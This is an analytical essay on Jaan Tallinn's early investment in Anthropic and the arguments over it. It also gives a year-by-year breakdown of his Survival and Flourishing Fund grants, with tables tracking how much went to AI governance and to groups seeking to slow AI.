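Anthropic (2021) announced on May 28 that it had raised $124 million for research needing large amounts of computing power. According to Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021), Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Tallinn also joined the second round, which Anthropic said was led by Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

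People often ask Tallinn why he invests in AI if he fears it. In the 2025 exchange he summed up his policy as "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start if he hadn't. He added that he gives more when he is richer, and that his giving is needed more if AI progresses faster.

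Together, the second and third grounds amount to a hedge. Shares in AI companies should be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is also when Tallinn most wants money to spend on safety. His argument then depends on the first ground. If his investment only replaced someone else's, it did little harm and the proceeds are a gain. But if it helped Anthropic start sooner or grow faster, he is paying to repair damage he helped cause.

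The critic argued that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up without Tallinn and Moskovitz. Tallinn disagreed and thought the founders might even have got a better valuation elsewhere. The critic later accepted that venture capitalists could probably have supplied a few hundred million dollars anyway. But Tallinn also said the founders did not want venture capital's profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy, and that having sympathetic investors may have helped them recruit. Both points weaken his defence, because they suggest that his money was worth more to Anthropic than the same sum from a venture fund, and so was not fully replaceable.

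He gave a different justification in 2024, telling Manifold that he invests to have a voice in AI companies and to displace investors who do not care. He said he tried not to accelerate the companies and was therefore "always like a small investor". That is hard to reconcile with leading Anthropic's first round, since a lead investor usually negotiates the terms and often puts in the most money. Although his stake may have been small beside FTX's later $500 million investment, which was four times the whole round, outside money does most to get a company going in its first round.

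Tallinn has also had little influence over Anthropic as a shareholder. Asked in 2024 whether he had told Amodei to stop, he said he had not tried, because it would not work. In 2026 he said that each shareholder's influence had shrunk as Anthropic grew, and that he had no direct part in the delay of Mythos. He had turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because he saw a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute. He gave up real influence by declining, though his shareholding creates a conflict too.

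Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer who writes about philosophy and AI, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans and views on safety, or to take part in work he thought increased the risk of catastrophe. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

Tallinn took Dai's refusal as support for an objection he considers fair. Functional decision theory, roughly, tells people to choose as if they were setting a policy for everyone who reasons as they do. One worried investor's refusal may make no difference, but if all of them refuse, AI companies lose a source of money and respectability. Dai replied that this was not his reasoning. He is unsure how to apply the theory to people, and suspects that their decisions are too loosely connected for one person's choice to determine anyone else's. If Dai is right,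 the objection is weaker than Tallinn thought. Dai's own reasons do not depend on the theory, and they are harder to answer by arguing that another investor could replace Tallinn's money. That investor could not replace Tallinn's endorsement, which carried weight because people knew he feared AI.

Tallinn agreed that signalling approval was a problem. It had made him hesitate, and he had discussed the investment with Yudkowsky around the time he made it. Still, it is not obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined. The critic suggested that he publish his concerns about a company before investing, so that people considering a job there would know what to watch for. Tallinn did not address this suggestion in his reply. He said that investors almost never worry that a start-up will do more harm than good, and that this habit leads many of them to dismiss the risk from AI.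 When the critic asked whether the safety work he had supported made up for the development he had helped to fund, he answered that "sign uncertainty sucks", and that assessors often discuss it in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds.

Tallinn's largest concession was about timing. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and he called this a big constraint on his giving. If dangerous AI arrives very soon, he wrote, his policy "does not work too well". The hedge would then fail in the very scenarios it is meant for, because his shares would be worth a fortune he could not spend. Anthropic's stock-market listing in 2026 should make his shares easier to sell. It also makes his defence easier to check, because he justifies the investment by what he will do with the proceeds, and he has less reason to hold them back once he can sell.

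## Whether the grants moved toward governance

The share of Tallinn's grants going to governance jumped in 2024, stayed high in 2025 and fell by more than half in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists the grants it recommends but does not sort them by subject, so this section counts a grant as governance if the recipient mainly does policy, legal, standards, diplomatic or advocacy work on AI or catastrophic risk. Almost all the grants are for general support, so each one counts in full or not at all.

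The rule excludes some work close to governance, including the AI Futures Project's forecasts of AI development, the Tarbell Center's training of journalists, and projects that gather the public's views on AI. It also excludes policy work on other subjects, such as new cities or shipping law. Some recipients could be classified either way. For example, 1Day Sooner, which campaigns on behalf of volunteers in vaccine trials, received $500,000 in 2022. Counting it would raise that year's share from 10% to 12%.

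The table covers the main application rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The announced totals, which include other donors' money, come from its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and its later announcements for 2025 and 2026.

| Year | Announced total, all donors | Tallinn's listed grants | To governance | Governance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $19.4M | $18.4M | $3.2M | 17% |
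| 2022 | $18.1M | $18.2M | $1.8M | 10% |
| 2023 | $42.3M | $29.7M | $2.7M | 9% |
| 2024 | $19.9M | $19.9M | $7.8M | 39% |
| 2025 | $34.9M | $34.3M | $13.0M | 38% |
| 2026 | $63.6M | $34.1M | $6.2M | 18% |

The governance share jumped in 2024 partly because Tallinn's total in these rounds fell by a third. With governance funding unchanged, that drop would have raised the share from 9% to 14%. But he gave governance groups almost three times as much as in 2023, and the number of governance recipients rose from 12 to 27. Including the Initiative Committee and the FlexHEG round lowers the 2024 share to 26%. It rises to 36% if chip hardware also counts as governance, on the grounds that the devices exist to enforce agreements.

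### The largest recipients in 2023 and 2024

In the first half of 2023, the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which later became METR, received the most, $3.2 million. FAR AI, a technical safety laboratory, received $3.1 million in two grants. Lightcone received $1.7 million, and Redwood Research, another technical safety laboratory, received $1.1 million. These four accounted for 46% of Tallinn's money in that round.

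In the 2024 main round, METR, FAR AI and Lightcone together received $1.1 million, under 6% of the total, and Redwood received nothing. The three largest grants went to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund ($1.6 million), the Center for AI Safety ($1.1 million) and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience ($1.1 million). Under the rule, the Action Fund and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience count as governance.

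A grant could be smaller for reasons other than lost interest in technical work. Lightcone received most of its 2024 money from the Initiative Committee, and at least one recommender held back on METR because he expected other donors to fund it.

### Hard cases

The Center for AI Safety does research and training as well as advocacy, so the count includes its Action Fund but not the center itself. METR's tests are technical, but companies and governments use them to decide what is safe to release. Palisade Research demonstrates dangerous AI behaviour, partly to persuade policymakers. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience clearly does policy work, but some of it concerns biological risk, and outsiders cannot tell how much of a general grant goes to AI.

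| Year | Governance share | Without the Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Adding the Center for AI Safety, METR and Palisade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 17% | 7% | 17% |
| 2022 | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 2023 | 9% | 9% | 24% |
| 2024 | 39% | 34% | 49% |
| 2025 | 38% | 36% | 44% |
| 2026 | 18% | 15% | 27% |

In every column, the governance share at least doubles from 2023 to 2024 and drops sharply in 2026. The size of the share is much less certain than the direction of these changes. If testing counts as governance, the METR team's $3.2 million alone makes 2023 look like a governance year.

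Mila, the Montreal institute, received $4 million from the Initiative Committee, which the rule excludes because Mila is mainly a research institute. Including the money would affect only the count across all channels, raising the 2024 share from 26% to 37%, more than any other single decision about that year.

### Other donors in 2023

The governance share for 2023 was low partly because another donor paid for much of the policy work. In the second half of that year, the Future of Life Institute also funded SFF's round and paid most of several policy grants. It gave the Centre for Long-Term Resilience $769,000 to Tallinn's $60,000, the Future Society $365,000 to his $11,000, and the Oxford China Policy Lab $252,000 to his $1,000. If the recommenders had assigned the full cost of all three to Tallinn, his governance share would have been higher even with the same judgments of the groups.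 Counting both donors' money raises the 2023 share from 9% to 13%, which is still a third of the 2024 figure.

A larger gap in the record concerns Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme. The Survival and Flourishing Fund included $9.62 million of Lightspeed's grants in its total for late 2023 at Tallinn's request, but its list of grants omits them. If Tallinn paid for all of them, governance's share of his grants that year would be 31% if all the Lightspeed money went to governance and 7% if none did. Neither extreme is likely, and even 31% is below the 2024 share of 39%.

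### Grants to slow or stop AI

Tallinn wrote in May 2024 that slowing the AI race should come first. Grants to groups that openly want to slow or stop AI are therefore a better test of whether his giving matched that priority than governance grants as a whole. Most governance grants do not fund advocacy for slowing AI. A standards group or a think tank on relations with China may make AI safer without slowing its development, and some of these groups would oppose a pause.

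On that test, the 2024 grants barely moved. SFF's 2024 and 2025 lists include no PauseAI group, although PauseAI is the best-known network campaigning for a halt to frontier development. In 2026 Tallinn gave $1,017,000 to PauseAI Global and $38,000 to PauseAI Deutschland, together about 3% of his money in the round. Dustin Moskovitz gave PauseAI Global $480,000 in the same year.

The change appears a year earlier in the grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Tallinn gave MIRI $823,000 through SFF in 2020, when it was known for mathematical research on AI alignment. It received no grant of its own from him in the 2021 to 2023 rounds. MIRI now argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. It received $54,000 in 2024 and a matching pledge of up to $1,607,000 in 2025, almost 5% of Tallinn's money in that round. In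 2026 it was among the recipients only as the legal home of two other projects.

Almost all of the 2025 pledge came from one panel, the Freedom Track. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, its three recommenders, including Mowshowitz, accounted for $1,561,000, and the six on the Main Track accounted for $46,000. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and its president, Nate Soares, both sat on that second panel. If they stood aside from the decision, that may help explain the Main Track's small figure.

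The pledge to MIRI and the grants to PauseAI suggest that Tallinn funded efforts toward the slowdown he had called for, but on a small scale and a year or two later. Some of the broader policy groups also help, since a pause would require people to draft laws and treaties.

### Matching pledges

SFF introduced matching pledges in 2025 for applicants who opted in. Each of these applicants chose a deadline and a matching rate between 0.25 and 4. Tallinn would add that many dollars for each outside dollar, up to a fixed maximum.

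A lower rate makes the money much harder to collect. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose 0.25, so it had to raise almost $2.8 million to collect its full $696,000. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose 3 and needed to raise only $90,000 to collect $270,000. MIRI chose 1. SFF had already awarded MIRI $215,000 of its pledge as an early grant, and MIRI had until December 31, 2025, to raise $1,392,000 and collect the same amount from Tallinn.

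Applicants had a reason to accept these terms, because SFF's software evaluated them more favorably if they took a pledge. It counted the benefit of the outside money they would have to raise. A pledge could therefore get an applicant a larger recommendation but leave it with less cash if its fundraising failed.

Tallinn gave competition for SFF's money as the reason for the scheme. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* also mentions letting other donors influence how much a group should receive. This adds judgement from outside the small circle of recommenders, but it also favours groups that already know rich people, so a new campaign with a popular message and few wealthy supporters could do badly.

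Pledges made up $9.7 million (28%) of the 2025 round, so the listed amounts are what Tallinn was willing to pay and not necessarily what he paid. Excluding everything SFF's list marks as a pledge hardly changes the governance share, which stays at 38% for 2025 and falls from 18% to 16% for 2026.

### The 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected its 2026 main round to distribute $14 million to $28 million. It put the final total at $63.64 million, with Moskovitz joining Tallinn as a second funder. Their listed grants come to about $29.0 million and $34.1 million.

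Tallinn therefore gave about as much in 2026 as in 2025, but his governance funding fell by $6.8 million. Eleven governance groups that had received $7.4 million from him in 2025 were not on the 2026 list, which more than accounts for the fall. They included MIRI, the AI Policy Institute ($1.6 million in 2025), a technology policy center at the RAND Corporation ($1.0 million) and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund ($0.8 million). SFF does not publish the names of unsuccessful applicants, so these groups may have applied and failed, found money elsewhere, or received it from Tallinn directly. His largest grants in 2026 went to Oath Technologies ($2.7 million), METR ($2.2 million) and Atlas Computing ($2.0 million), none of which count as governance under the rule.

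The Future of Life Institute helps explain the low figure for 2023, but Moskovitz's giving does not similarly explain the fall. He paid for most of some policy grants, including $1.7 million of the $2.2 million for the Effective Institutions Project. However, governance received only 21% of his money and 19% of the two donors' combined giving.

SFF also announced three themed rounds for 2026, on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment, none of which is about AI governance. They do not affect the count because the list of grants has no separate results for them, but they suggest that SFF was widening its interests while Tallinn was calling more urgently for limits on AI.

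Governance's share of Tallinn's giving for 2026 would rise from 18% to 29%, however, if it included the $5 million he has guaranteed for a prize for inspections between AI laboratories. That amount equals four fifths of what he gave to governance in the 2026 main round. His matching money adds $1 for every $2 from other funders, so they would have to give $10 million to bring the prize to its maximum. But he pays only if laboratories agree to the inspections.

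### Did Tallinn change, or did the applicants and recommenders?

Recommenders, not Tallinn, chose most of these grants, and they chose from the groups that applied. The shift in 2024 may therefore have happened because more good policy groups existed, or because a new panel liked them better.

Of the 27 governance recipients in 2024, 16 had never appeared on SFF's list before. They received $3.2 million, equal to more than 60% of the increase over 2023. Governments had become much more interested in AI after ChatGPT, and people founded organisations to advise and lobby them. Tallinn would probably have funded some of these new groups even if his aims had not changed.

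Tallinn is closer to the Initiative Committee's decisions than to the main round's, so if he had been driving the shift toward governance himself, the committee's governance share should have been at least as high. In 2024 it was only 15%, against 39% in the main round. However, counting the Mila grant as governance would raise the committee's share to 39% and remove the difference, so this evidence depends largely on how that grant is classified. The committee also paid for chip prototypes, which suggests that Tallinn pursued his own interest in governance partly through hardware.

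The recommenders' influence is clearer in the 2025 round, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund published what each panel recommended. The Freedom Track put 47% of its money into governance, compared with 30% for the Main Track. If the Freedom Track had given governance the same share as the Main Track did, governance's share of the whole round would have been about 31% instead of 38%.

But Tallinn influenced that too. SFF expected the Freedom Track to direct $2 million to $4 million, and the track directed $14.0 million. His estimates set that budget, so he must have rated the track's members highly, perhaps because he shared their preference for policy work or just because he trusted their judgement.

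In 2026 Tallinn and Moskovitz had the same applicants and recommenders, and their governance shares were similar, at 18% for Tallinn and 21% for Moskovitz. This would be expected if the process mattered more than the donor. Moskovitz's $3.0 million for Lightcone also suggests this, since he is the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which had been unwilling to support Lightcone. The comparison is imperfect because two donors in one round can divide the recipients between them, and Tallinn funded some groups alone. Still, he paid about two thirds of the cost of PauseAI Global, and his grants to PauseAI match his public position most closely.
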